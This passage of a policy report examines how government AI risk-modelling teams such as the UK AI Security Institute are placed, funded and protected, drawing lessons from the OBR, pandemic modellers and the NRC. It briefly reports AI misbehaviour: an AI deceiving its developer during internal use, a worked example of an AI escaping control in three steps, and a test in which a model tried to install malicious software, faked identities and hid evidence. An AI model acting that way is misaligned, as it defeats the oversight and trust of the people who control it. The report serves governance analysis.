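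| Standards agency | Usually limited | By agreement | Moderate, since ministers influence its leadership and priorities | Can publish methods for others to adopt |
| Regulator | Limited, unless the agencies agree to share | Can demand it, if the law allows | Lower, if the law protects its head | Can order changes, fine companies or block releases |
| Security or intelligence body | Best | By agreement, plus whatever it finds out for itself | High, and hard for outsiders to see | Can warn targets and disrupt attackers |

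A risk-modelling team inside a ministry can show the minister a forecast the same afternoon, but the minister can just as quickly ask the team to work on a different question or soften its summary.

Developers may be more open with a standards agency, because it can't punish them. But the agency usually knows little about attackers, so its risk models will probably be better at describing what AI systems can do than at estimating how often people will misuse them.

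Of the four, only the regulator can directly enforce a risk threshold. But once a finding can lead to a fine, the developer's lawyers will want to read every answer before the modellers see it. Researchers may also tell the modellers less in informal conversation, as with a board committee.

A security body knows most about attackers and may neglect harms that involve no attacker, such as an AI system that escapes its developer's control by accident. It also has to keep much of its reasoning secret. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has said Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure in the next two years. The warning helps planners, but as reported by The Straits Times, it gives no probability, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

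### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading AI systems, often before release. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Burnham abolished the department on his first day in office and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Responsibility for AI regulation went to a new business department, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. The people who model the risks therefore now work in a different department from those who would write the rules.

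AISI is part ministry team and part security body. It isn't an arm's-length body, and the July move shows how easily a prime minister can change whom it answers to. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the wider national security community among its partners. These partners give AISI access to threat information that no developer has.

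Working with secret information also makes recruitment harder, because some posts require the highest level of vetting. In one advert, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asked for around five years of UK residence for this vetting, while its careers page mentioned ten or more. These rules exclude many candidates who have recently moved to Britain.

AISI has no formal power over model releases. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* explains that the institute does not approve or ban models, but shares its findings with developers so that they can strengthen their safeguards. Its influence depends on whether developers and ministers act on those findings.

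The AI Security Institute (AISI) claims "direct lines to No. 10" in its job adverts, and there is some evidence for this. In November 2026 its two directors briefed Burnham on the growing risks from AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They were "highly uncertain", but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The next day Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee, and he had AISI publish the letter. He also announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

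Probably few risk modellers anywhere have reached a head of government so quickly. But the passages that Burnham and the press quoted contain no probability, so nobody could compare them with a risk threshold. The letter also suited the prime minister, who wanted an international agreement on AI, so a finding he would rather not hear would be a better test of the direct line.

### Which AISI teams do the modelling

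The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes several groups that build risk models or forecasts in its job adverts and research pages. One of them, Strategic Awareness, studies where AI is heading. In its *Research Scientist* advert for that team, AISI seeks people who can forecast AI progress, track warning signs and write briefs for senior decision-makers. An earlier advert, on the job site Jobijoba, described the work as "scenario-based foresight".

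The AI Security Institute's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* advert announced a new team to model how AI agents could cause harm. It argued that risk models for agents were far less developed than those for hacking or for chemical and biological weapons. The new team would work out scenarios in detail, such as an AI system deceiving its developer during internal use, and judge which safeguards the government could put in place.

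Other modellers work inside a single area of risk. *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes risk modelling as one of three strands of the institute's work on crime. With advice from specialists in serious crime, the researchers look for the stages of a crime at which AI would help criminals most. AISI's researchers on autonomous systems use fault trees, a method borrowed from industries such as nuclear power. A fault tree starts from a disaster and traces back everything that would have to go wrong to cause it.

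It is hard to tell from outside which of these teams still exist:

| Team | Latest public sign of it |
|---|---|
| Strategic Awareness | Recruiting in March 2026 |
| Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations | An advert with a deadline of 8 March 2026 |
| Criminal misuse | Launched in February 2025, and later advertised for a new leader |
| Cyber and Autonomous Systems | Inviting applications in July 2026 |

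In March, the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a *Product Lead, Strategic Awareness*. The last team in the table, listed in AISI's *Expression of Interest*, seems to combine two areas that the research agenda had listed separately. In August, AISI was also recruiting for "agentic controls and forensics". The agentic risk modelling team may have started as planned, or AISI may have moved its work into one of these newer groups. Anyone assessing AISI's structure would need to ask for a current organisation chart.

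### One forecasting team or modellers in each risk area

The developers discussed earlier faced a similar choice between a central team and specialists. AISI's two kinds of team also seem to have different readers. Strategic Awareness writes for officials and ministers, who want to know roughly what AI will be able to do in a few years and what would show that those capabilities were arriving early. The advert for the agentic team asked for people who could tell AISI's own testers which tests would be most informative.

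Suppose an AI system has to get through three steps to escape its developer's control. Modellers put the chance of the first at 90%, the second at 80% and the third between 1% and 50% (all invented figures). The overall chance is then between 0.7% and 36%. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the third step, so that is the step to test. A team that writes for ministers would seldom go into this much detail.

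But if every risk area has its own modellers, each team may make its own forecast of AI progress. For example, the cyber modellers might expect AI agents to be able to work unsupervised for a week by 2027, while the crime modellers don't expect this until 2029. Ministers would then receive briefings based on contradictory forecasts, and might not notice because the dates would be buried among the assumptions.

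A central team could sensibly forecast what AI will be able to do, while modellers in each area estimate the harm. The area modellers would have to use the central forecast or explain in writing why they hadn't. AISI's adverts from early 2026 are consistent with this division, since Strategic Awareness covered trends in AI capabilities and the other teams covered particular harms. The adverts do not show whether the teams had to use the same forecasts.

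### The American and European alternatives

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. The department kept it within its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and asked it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to test AI systems for demonstrable risks in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. Taken literally, "demonstrable" leaves little room for modelling a kind of harm that nobody has seen yet. The department also told CAISI to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation, which gave the testers a role in promoting the industry.

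The White House has held more of the real power over AI models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A standards agency can inform such decisions if its results arrive in time and someone is required to read them. It isn't publicly clear whether a risk model informed any of these decisions.

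The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, comes closest to being a regulator. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, fine them, evaluate their models and restrict dangerous ones. Developers do much of the risk modelling, as the EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories to do. This is fairly close to the division of labour that Touzet and colleagues outline, except that the EU has not set a numerical limit on tolerable risk.

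A scientific panel of experts independent of AI developers advises the office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a formal warning called a qualified alert. The alert gives the panel a right to be heard, but the Commission can decide not to act on it. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer on its behalf. Its members are outside experts rather than a standing staff of modellers, so someone else would have to keep a risk model up to date between alerts.

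The EU's legal powers have limits too. The AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so an American developer's internal prototype may fall outside it. The Hugging Face attack, for example, involved AI systems that OpenAI was still testing.

### Ministers who also promote the industry

The ministers responsible for AISI have also had to attract AI companies to Britain. DSIT set up areas where data centres can get power and planning approval more easily, and oversaw a state-backed fund that invests in British AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. One of those companies, Isomorphic Labs, belongs to Alphabet. Alphabet also owns Google DeepMind, whose models AISI tests. An OpenAI data centre was among the first big projects until the company pulled out, blaming regulation and energy costs.

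If AISI had alarming results about an OpenAI model in the week its minister was trying to win that data centre back, the minister could ask for one more round of checks. That would delay the finding until after the deal without suppressing it outright.

The move to the Cabinet Office only partly separates AISI from ministers with this conflict. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department, which share control of the investment fund. Executives quoted in ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* welcomed his promotion, and one hoped it would bring British technology companies more government backing. Burnham's new cabinet committee is also supposed to pursue AI's opportunities while managing its dangers. Still, the prime minister has to weigh AI against all the government's other concerns, whereas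 a technology minister's success depends heavily on the technology sector.

Jade Leung, AISI's vice-chair, also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had already combined a senior post at AISI with advising the prime minister. Combining these roles is an efficient way to get AISI's findings heard. But someone who helps lead the institute then also helps decide what to do about its findings, so other people should check the analysis.

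The government's main reply to worries about independence is that AISI's staff are scientists. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, made this argument when he renamed the institute in February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said they were not politicians, "nor should they be". He also rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", which may have made it harder for AISI's scientists to bring him a pessimistic forecast.

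A stronger safeguard is AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025. The government has promised to publish it regularly, so people would notice a missing edition. It also makes no policy recommendations, which keeps the analysis separate from policy decisions. Ministers can still choose which findings to emphasise. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* began its account of the findings by saying that safeguards were improving, and only then said that the safeguards on every system tested could still be bypassed.

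### Access that others can withdraw

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI can't compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 it became clear that AISI also relies on the goodwill of the US government. A White House office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic had not given AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a group of American organisations.

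Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and could still test models representing industry-wide jumps in capability. This is a fair point about forecasting, because if two companies' models are about equally good at hacking, a forecaster who has tested one can make a reasonable guess about the other. His argument is weaker if the model AISI has not tested is the most capable one, or if the question is about its safeguards, which differ between companies.

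AISI regained its access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The British government had played down the problem throughout and said that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also admitted that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A 17-day interruption is short for a team that updates its risk models once a year, but it could matter a great deal to one that has to advise ministers before a launch.

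Voluntary access may also affect what an institute is willing to publish. Suppose each critical report has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of leading a developer to withdraw access. An institute that publishes six such reports a year then has a 47% chance of losing access to at least one developer's models that year. Its director might start to soften or delay reports even if no developer has made a threat.

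There is no public evidence that AISI has held back a finding for this reason, and there is some evidence to the contrary. According to Eastern Eye, AISI revealed that Anthropic's Mythos model had tried to install malicious software in a test, created fake identities and then tried to conceal the evidence. AISI disclosed this embarrassing finding while it still depended on Anthropic for access. AISI says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive. That is reasonable for weapons research, but it makes it harder for outsiders to know why something was left out.

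One remedy is to give AISI legal powers. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argued that AISI should become the regulator for the most powerful systems because it already has the expertise. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the developers of these systems, but the government had not yet introduced a bill.

A law requiring developers to share their models would protect AISI if a developer changed its mind about cooperating. It would have helped less in September, because American companies would have faced a British order to share their models and an American request to withhold them. If AISI also had to enforce the law, developers might become as guarded with its modellers as they are with other regulators. The government could avoid some of that guardedness by giving the enforcement powers to a separate body and guaranteeing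 AISI's modellers a copy of whatever that body obtains.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would make AISI less dependent on early access to models. They suggest that it help build up the British industry that tests and checks AI systems, and do more research on subjects such as tracing what AI agents do. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff. Risk modellers can cope without early access better than testers can, because they can do much of their work with released models, police records and incident reports. Their estimates for the newest systems would be less certain, so they should give wider ranges.

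### How failure would show in a government team

A new name after an election is a reason to check whether an institute's work has changed. The UK institute and its American counterpart both lost the word "safety" from their names seven months after their countries' 2024 elections. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the UK institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and announced the new criminal misuse team. It also promised that the institute's work would not change, and Kyle's speech still listed the loss of human control among its research subjects. The renaming therefore seems to have changed the UK institute's emphasis more than its modelling.

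One could judge other cases by asking for the last risk model on each subject that a new remit dropped, and why the subject was dropped. If the evidence had changed, the modellers should be able to point to what changed. If the risk estimate had not fallen when the work stopped, the decision was political, though ministers may be entitled to make it.

Reorganisations can do damage even when the remit stays the same. Raconteur reports that AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Losing three or four people can ruin a modelling team, so the number who leave in the year after a move matters more than the total headcount. At the end of November, four months after the announcement, AISI's website still placed it in the abolished department. That delay is trivial, but a similar one in renewing security clearances or data-sharing agreements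 would be serious.

Findings held back to protect access are harder to detect. One check is to compare an institute's reports on models it needs permission to test with its reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. If the institute reports on open-weight models within weeks but takes months over the others, or if the tone differs, it may be protecting its access. These differences can also have innocent causes, because open-weight models often have weaker safeguards and confidential ones need more legal checks. Someone with clearance should therefore compare the original drafts as well as the published versions.

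Parliament could ask for a yearly count of findings that the institute has shown to a developer but not published, grouped by the reason for withholding them. The institute could provide this without revealing secrets. If "commercial sensitivity" became a more common reason each year while "national security" stayed level, a committee would have good grounds to ask what developers were getting in return for giving the institute access.

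## What older public modelling bodies show

No law fixes the AI Security Institute's place in government, so a new prime minister could move it to another department on their first day. Some older public modelling bodies have stronger protection, and four of them show how different designs have worked.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts the UK's economy and public finances under its own Act of Parliament. SPI-M-O, a network of academics with a government secretariat, modelled Covid-19 for British ministers. The Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics (CFA) is a team inside the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research is part of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, but is separate from the licensing staff.

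| | OBR | SPI-M-O | CFA | NRC research office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its head | The finance minister, with a parliamentary committee's consent | Health officials | CDC leaders | The NRC's commissioners |
| Who asks the questions | Parliament, through the law, and the Treasury | Government departments and a senior science committee | CDC leaders and state health departments | The commissioners and the licensing staff |
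| What data it can demand | Anything relevant that ministers and departments hold | None by law | Little, since states mostly share data voluntarily | Plant data, through the NRC's powers |
| What it must publish | All its main reports | Nothing by law | Nothing under a law of its own | Mostly a matter of NRC policy |
| Who must respond | The Treasury, to its report on fiscal risks | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody outside the NRC |

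### The OBR's legal protections

Under the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the UK's finance minister) appoints the OBR's chair with the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. The chair serves a five-year term and can serve at most two. The Chancellor can dismiss the chair only on listed grounds and with the committee's consent. One of those grounds is being "unable, unfit or unwilling" to do the job, which could cover a lot, so the committee's consent probably protects the chair more than the list does.

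The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) must forecast the economy and the public finances at least twice a year. The Treasury can give it guidance on when to do this, but not on its methods. The OBR isn't allowed to examine alternative policies, which keeps it out of political arguments. A similar ban would limit an AI risk-modelling team more than it limits the OBR, because comparing possible safeguards is one of the main uses of a risk model.

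The UK government prepared its 2022 "mini-budget" without the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), as *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026) describes. In 2024 Parliament required the Treasury to request an OBR forecast before ministers announce any large tax or spending measure, except temporary responses to emergencies. If the Treasury doesn't, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and publish its own costing. An AI body with the same duty would tell Parliament when a developer released a model without a required risk estimate, and then produce an estimate itself.

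The OBR also has a right to any government information it reasonably needs, and officials have to explain it to the OBR. This right covers only the government's own records. A public body modelling AI risk would need a wider right, since the developers hold most of the evidence.

Ministers can still ignore the results. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* calls the OBR a referee and says the government is free to disagree with it. The Treasury must reply to the OBR's report on fiscal risks, but it took nine months to answer the September 2024 edition, according to the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability report* (2025). A reply that slow would be useless for an AI release. The OBR also publishes a log of its substantive contacts with Treasury ministers and their advisers, which an AI body could copy with very little effort.

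Despite its basis in law, the OBR relies on analysts across government to produce its forecasts, and Curtice and colleagues describe this reliance as possibly unsustainable. Of the 35 national fiscal watchdogs in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, only two others make their government's official forecasts. Belgium's has twice the OBR's staff and the Netherlands' has about three times as many. Parliament can also change the law. Since the Finance Act 2026, the OBR has had to assess only once a year whether the government is meeting its main fiscal target, although it still forecasts twice a year.

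### The OBR's record

Each year the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) must assess the accuracy of its own past forecasts. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) covers the 2024–25 financial year, when the government borrowed £152bn. The OBR had forecast £85bn two years ahead and £87bn one year ahead. Inflation and interest rates had stayed higher than it expected, and a new government had raised spending. The OBR has to assume that stated policy will continue, so part of the miss was not a forecasting mistake. An AI risk estimate can also turn out wrong without a modelling mistake if the developer changes its safeguards after the modellers finish.

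A scenario from July 2020 came closer, at £116bn. But its figures were about £216bn too low for spending and £180bn too low for tax and other receipts, and the two errors mostly cancelled out. A risk model that multiplies several estimates can also be right because its errors happen to cancel out, so reviewers should score each estimate as well as the final result.

Over its first 15 years, the OBR underestimated annual growth by an average of 0.4 percentage points one year ahead, and overestimated it by 0.3 points two years ahead and 0.7 points five years ahead, according to MNI, a financial news service. Outside forecasters made much the same mistakes, which suggests that politics was not the cause. Independence protects a forecaster from ministers' wishes, but an independent forecaster can still share the mistaken assumptions of its profession.

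The OBR published these results in July 2025, when they were unwelcome to the government. The Chancellor had a margin of just under £10bn against her fiscal rules, and a JP Morgan economist told Schomberg of Reuters that even a small cut to the growth forecast could cost between £9bn and £18bn a year. The OBR then became more pessimistic about productivity, which added to expectations of tax rises before that autumn's Budget. The AI Security Institute's letter to the prime minister did not provide this kind of test.

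### The early release of the November 2025 forecast

The OBR's worst failure was in how it set up its website, not in its forecasts. The mistake let people outside government open its report on 26 November 2025, almost an hour before the Chancellor announced her Budget. An initial review found 43 downloads. The National Cyber Security Centre later counted at least 24,701, and found that the same fault had allowed early access to the March 2025 report, according to PQ Magazine's *One big leak*.

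Richard Hughes, the chair, apologised to Parliament that day. He resigned within about a week, after investigators called the error the "worst failure" in the OBR's history, according to Civil Service World's *OBR chair Richard Hughes quits over Budget-document bungle*. Hughes was an economist, but the failure was in running a secure website. Curtice and colleagues suggest hiring a chief executive or chief operating officer to run the organisation day to day, so that the forecasters can concentrate on forecasts. An AI risk-modelling body should hire one from the start, since a leaked account of the weakest step in an attack could do more lasting damage than a leaked budget.

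The resignation also showed how much a very small leadership can be disrupted by one departure. The OBR's forecasting committee has three members, and after Hughes left, the other two had to produce the March 2026 forecast. The Treasury Committee did not approve his successor, Jonathan Haskel, until July. Beyond the Vote (2026) quotes the Treasury Committee's complaint that the Treasury had been slow to nominate someone and then expected MPs to hurry. The power to approve an appointment therefore doesn't let a committee control how long a post stays empty. An AI body's founding law could set a deadline for nominations and name an acting head in advance.

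As an interim fix, the OBR began publishing its forecasts through the government's own website, but its design survived the crisis. In September 2026 the Treasury Committee rejected calls for fundamental reform of the OBR's position or independence (*Don't shoot the messenger*, 2026). By October Haskel was in post and presenting a new forecast.

### SPI-M-O

SPI-M-O, the operational arm of the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling, had no founding law. Most of its members kept their university jobs, and civil servants organised the work. Several groups would model the same question separately, then meet to agree on a joint statement. That statement went to SAGE, the committee of scientists that advises the government in emergencies, and the government's chief scientific and medical advisers took SAGE's conclusions to ministers.

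This arrangement gave the government many independent models within weeks, which no small permanent team could have produced. An error in one model was also easier to spot when several other groups were working on the same question.

Late data weakened the UK's Covid-19 modelling at first. SAGE's minutes of 13 March 2020 record that data had been reaching the modellers five to seven days late, and that the UK probably had more cases than SAGE had thought. When cases double every four days, a six-day lag hides almost two-thirds of them. A right to information like the OBR's would have let the modellers demand faster data, but it couldn't have sped up counting in hospitals.

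The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's 2024 report on preparedness found that before the pandemic ministers had not heard a wide enough range of scientific opinion and had not challenged what they did hear. It also found that advisers were not free to express dissent. The inquiry's November 2025 report on political decisions praised the quality and speed of SAGE's advice, but found that the government had made that advice less useful by not stating clear objectives. Modellers can estimate deaths under different policies, but someone else has to decide how many deaths, school closures or lost jobs are acceptable.

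The modellers also depended on officials for their questions. In December 2021 a journalist asked Graham Medley, who chaired SPI-M-O, why it had not modelled a milder outcome for the omicron variant. Medley replied that the group generally modelled what it was asked to, and that decision-makers were mostly interested in situations where they would have to act. Focusing on those situations is a sensible use of scarce time, but readers who see only the bad scenarios may mistake them for the forecast. An AI team in the same position should publish the question it received alongside its answer, and keep some time for questions that nobody has asked.

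Preliminary work can also reach the public without going through this process. When the government announced England's second lockdown on 31 October 2020, it showed a chart with a scenario of about 4,000 deaths a day. The modelling was several weeks old, and the UK Statistics Authority responded by calling for more transparency about the data and assumptions behind such figures.

### The Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics

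The CDC launched the Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics (CFA) in 2022, after American officials had relied heavily on university volunteers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The CFA was meant to have permanent staff who could start modelling an outbreak on its first day and already knew the officials who would use the results. It also funds academic groups, so it keeps some of the benefits of a network.

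A team inside the agency can hear about an odd cluster of cases before anyone publishes it, and can find out which decision a health official has to make that week. An AI modelling team inside research has the same advantages. Each team also depends on the leaders above it for its staff and priorities.

Being inside the CDC doesn't solve the data problem for the Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics (CFA). American states control most public health data and generally share it by agreement, so the CFA can have excellent access to the CDC's files and still lack a state's data.

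The CFA makes forecasts that outsiders can check. In August 2025 the CDC published its outlook for the coming winter, forecasting that the combined peak in hospital admissions for Covid-19, flu and RSV (another respiratory virus) would be similar to the previous winter's. But the team is politically exposed. The government had announced about 2,400 job cuts at the CDC that spring, and in August the White House dismissed the agency's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office. She told the Senate that she had refused to approve vaccine recommendations in advance. No comparable dispute over a CFA forecast has become public, but the CFA's staff would have had good reason to wonder what might happen to them if they published an unwelcome forecast.

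### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research office

Until 1975, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished it and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Act also created the NRC's research office, separate from the offices that license reactors. The commissioners appoint the research office's director, so officials under pressure to finish a licence don't control the career of the person estimating the risk.

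Licensing staff can send the research office formal requests, which keeps some of its work tied to real decisions. The office also maintains its own risk models of American plants, so the NRC can check for itself when an operator claims that a fault hardly matters.

Legal separation did not guarantee a sound risk model. In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full attempt to calculate the risk of a reactor accident. The study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 outside reviewers couldn't tell whether such estimates were too high or too low, but they concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small coolant leak and mistakes by its operators. The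 study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, so regulators could have learned from its accident scenarios even though they were right to distrust its overall estimates.

The 1978 reviewers also wanted the NRC to learn more from events at working plants. The research office has since run a programme that studies "accident precursors", faults that could have led to core damage if other things had also gone wrong. Operators must report such events, and the analysts estimate how close each one came to core damage. By 2002, acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaving only a thin lining. The analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

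In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reorganise and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order could not abolish the NRC's research office, because Congress had created it by law. But legal protection from abolition doesn't stop an office from losing its best staff or having too little time to answer questions before a licensing deadline.

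### Whether independent forecasters reduce bias

The best evidence that officials shade their forecasts comes from government budgets. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, governments expected their budget balances to be better than they turned out, and the error grew with distance:

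| Years ahead | Average over-optimism about the budget balance |
|---|---|
| One | 0.2% of GDP |
| Two | 0.8% of GDP |
| Three | 1.5% of GDP |

The optimistic bias in official forecasts was worse in booms, when ministers could assume that the good times would last. Frankel found that Chile was an exception, with no overall optimism in its official forecasts, even in booms. Chile's government must base its budget on outside expert panels' estimates of the long-run copper price and the economy's trend growth rate. The finance ministry still does the calculation, but it can't choose the two assumptions it would be most tempted to inflate.

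An AI developer could easily copy Chile's arrangement by leaving its modellers inside research and having an outside panel set only the most important inputs, such as the chance that an attack succeeds with the AI system's help. But Chile is only one country, and copper prices rose sharply in the years Frankel studied, so even a mediocre panel might have looked cautious.

Later studies reached similar conclusions. Frankel and Schreger (2013) found that euro-area governments were especially over-optimistic when their deficits exceeded the EU's limit of 3% of GDP. They tended to forecast a rapid improvement that didn't come. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution supplied the budget forecasts. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019) also found that countries with independent fiscal councils had more accurate and less optimistic forecasts, and complied better with their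 fiscal rules.

But the countries that set up such councils may have been different from the start. Suppose, using invented figures, that careful governments overestimate their budget balances by 0.3% of GDP and optimistic ones by 1.5%, and that only the careful ones create councils. Countries with councils would then show 1.2 percentage points less bias, even if no council ever changed a forecast. Countries may also create councils after a crisis, when everyone has become more pessimistic anyway. The same caution applies to the estimate, cited by Curtice and colleagues, that fiscal rules with an independent monitor lower a government's borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points.

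It is hard to measure the effect of a fiscal council by comparing a country's forecasts before and after it created one, as Britain's experience with the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) shows. In 2024 ministers told Parliament that the OBR's forecasts had typically been more accurate than the Treasury's earlier ones, according to Parallel Parliament. Yet the OBR's 2023 working paper found that the OBR's average errors were larger than the Treasury's at every forecast horizon, because of the pandemic. Both can be true if the OBR did better in most years and much worse in one or two. The Treasury never had to forecast through a pandemic, so neither comparison isolates the effect of independence.

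The research gives good reason to think that governments bias the forecasts they control, and moderate reason to think that independent forecasters are less biased. It is better evidence about AI than the bank studies in one respect, because it measures the estimates themselves rather than profits. But it compares ministers with independent institutions, so it doesn't show whether a modeller would be less biased under a chief risk officer than under a head of research.

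### Which lessons need frequent outcomes

All of this research depends on being able to score forecasts. The IFS's *Chancellors' responses to economic news* (2023) plots at least five official borrowing forecasts for every financial year since 1982–83, or about 200 over four decades. Statisticians also publish new borrowing figures every month, so in September 2026 the OBR could already report that borrowing for the year was £8.1bn above the path in its March forecast.

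Even with so much data, bias takes years to establish. Suppose errors in yearly growth forecasts typically vary by 1.5 percentage points either way (an invented figure). Distinguishing an average bias of 0.7 points from bad luck would then take about 19 independent years. AI risk modellers could not wait for that many catastrophes to check their forecasts for bias.

An AI body therefore can't use a track record to earn trust in its catastrophe estimates, as the OBR does with its borrowing forecasts. A board or minister deciding whether to reappoint the chief modeller would have to judge the reasoning behind the estimates instead. Without a track record, it would also be harder to show that a dismissal was unfair, so the rule that a committee must consent matters more for AI than for the OBR.

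The OBR's other legal protections don't rely on scoring. Even if no one ever learns whether an estimate was right, someone can check whether a department handed over the data, whether the body published its report, and whether ministers acted without asking for an estimate. SPI-M-O's practice of having several groups model the same question separately doesn't rely on scoring either.

An AI team can borrow the OBR's scoring for its forecasts of AI capabilities, because these can later be checked against what happened. A good record would show that the team understands AI progress, but not that it is right about how many criminals would use a new capability or how much harm they would do.

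For the harm itself, the NRC's precursor programme is the better example. To use invented figures, suppose modellers estimate a 0.5% chance of an AI catastrophe each year. Three serious incidents then happen in one year, and analysts judge that they had a 2%, a 1% and a 0.5% chance of ending in catastrophe. These add up to 3.5%, seven times the modellers' estimate. It may have been an unlucky year, but after two or three like it the modellers should raise their estimate.

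The method has two weaknesses. Analysts need a risk model to judge how close an incident came to an accident, so the check can miss scenarios that the model omits. They also need to know about the incidents. American law requires reactor operators to report theirs, but without a similar duty, an AI developer could make its systems look safer by reporting less.

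## Paying for the team without controlling its findings

A law can protect a chief modeller from dismissal, but whoever sets the team's budget still decides how much evidence goes into its estimates, even if they never read the findings and don't want to influence them.

### What the budget has to cover

Salaries are usually the biggest cost. The team also needs money for elicitation panels, data on incidents and attackers, and computing power to run AI systems. If it works on weapons or uses secret intelligence, it needs secure rooms, separate networks and vetted staff. The host should pay for outside validation from a separate budget, because a team that has to cut spending would be tempted to start with the outside checks on its own work.

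The Monte Carlo simulation in the SaferAI method needs very little computing. Testing AI agents on long tasks needs far more, because one attempt isn't enough to show what an agent can do. Suppose an agent succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of its attempts. A team that has enough computing for 20 attempts has a 64% chance of seeing at least one success. With five attempts, the chance falls to 23%, and the team will probably conclude that the agent can't do the task. A shortage of computing can therefore lower a risk estimate even if no one tampers with it.

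Without permission to test an unreleased model, even a well-funded team has to guess about it from older ones. If a developer or government hires modellers before arranging access and computing, they will mostly be limited to reading other people's reports.

### A worked budget and a 20% cut

In this invented example, a team has £3.0m a year, of which £1.8m pays for twelve staff, £0.4m for four elicitation panels, and £0.8m for computing and data. Its host pays separately for secure rooms and validation. The host then cuts the team's budget by 20%, or £0.6m, and asks the team's head not to dismiss anyone. The head cancels all four panels and cuts spending on computing and data by a quarter.

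| | Before the cut | No dismissals | Two dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | £1.8m (twelve) | £1.8m (twelve) | £1.5m (ten) |
| Elicitation panels | £0.4m (four) | None | £0.3m (three) |
| Computing and data | £0.8m | £0.6m | £0.6m |
| Total | £3.0m | £2.4m | £2.4m |

The team can lose its outside evidence without anyone losing their job, so the organisation chart would not show the change. In the hospital example, the team would have to reuse the old panel's estimate of a 4.8% chance of success with AI. If a new panel would have estimated 6% for a more capable system, the team would still report an added loss of £280m when the updated estimate would be £400m.

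Dismissing two people is more painful and saves the same amount (ignoring redundancy pay), but it preserves three of the panels. Few managers would choose it unless pressed to, because dismissals, unlike cancelled panels, cause arguments.

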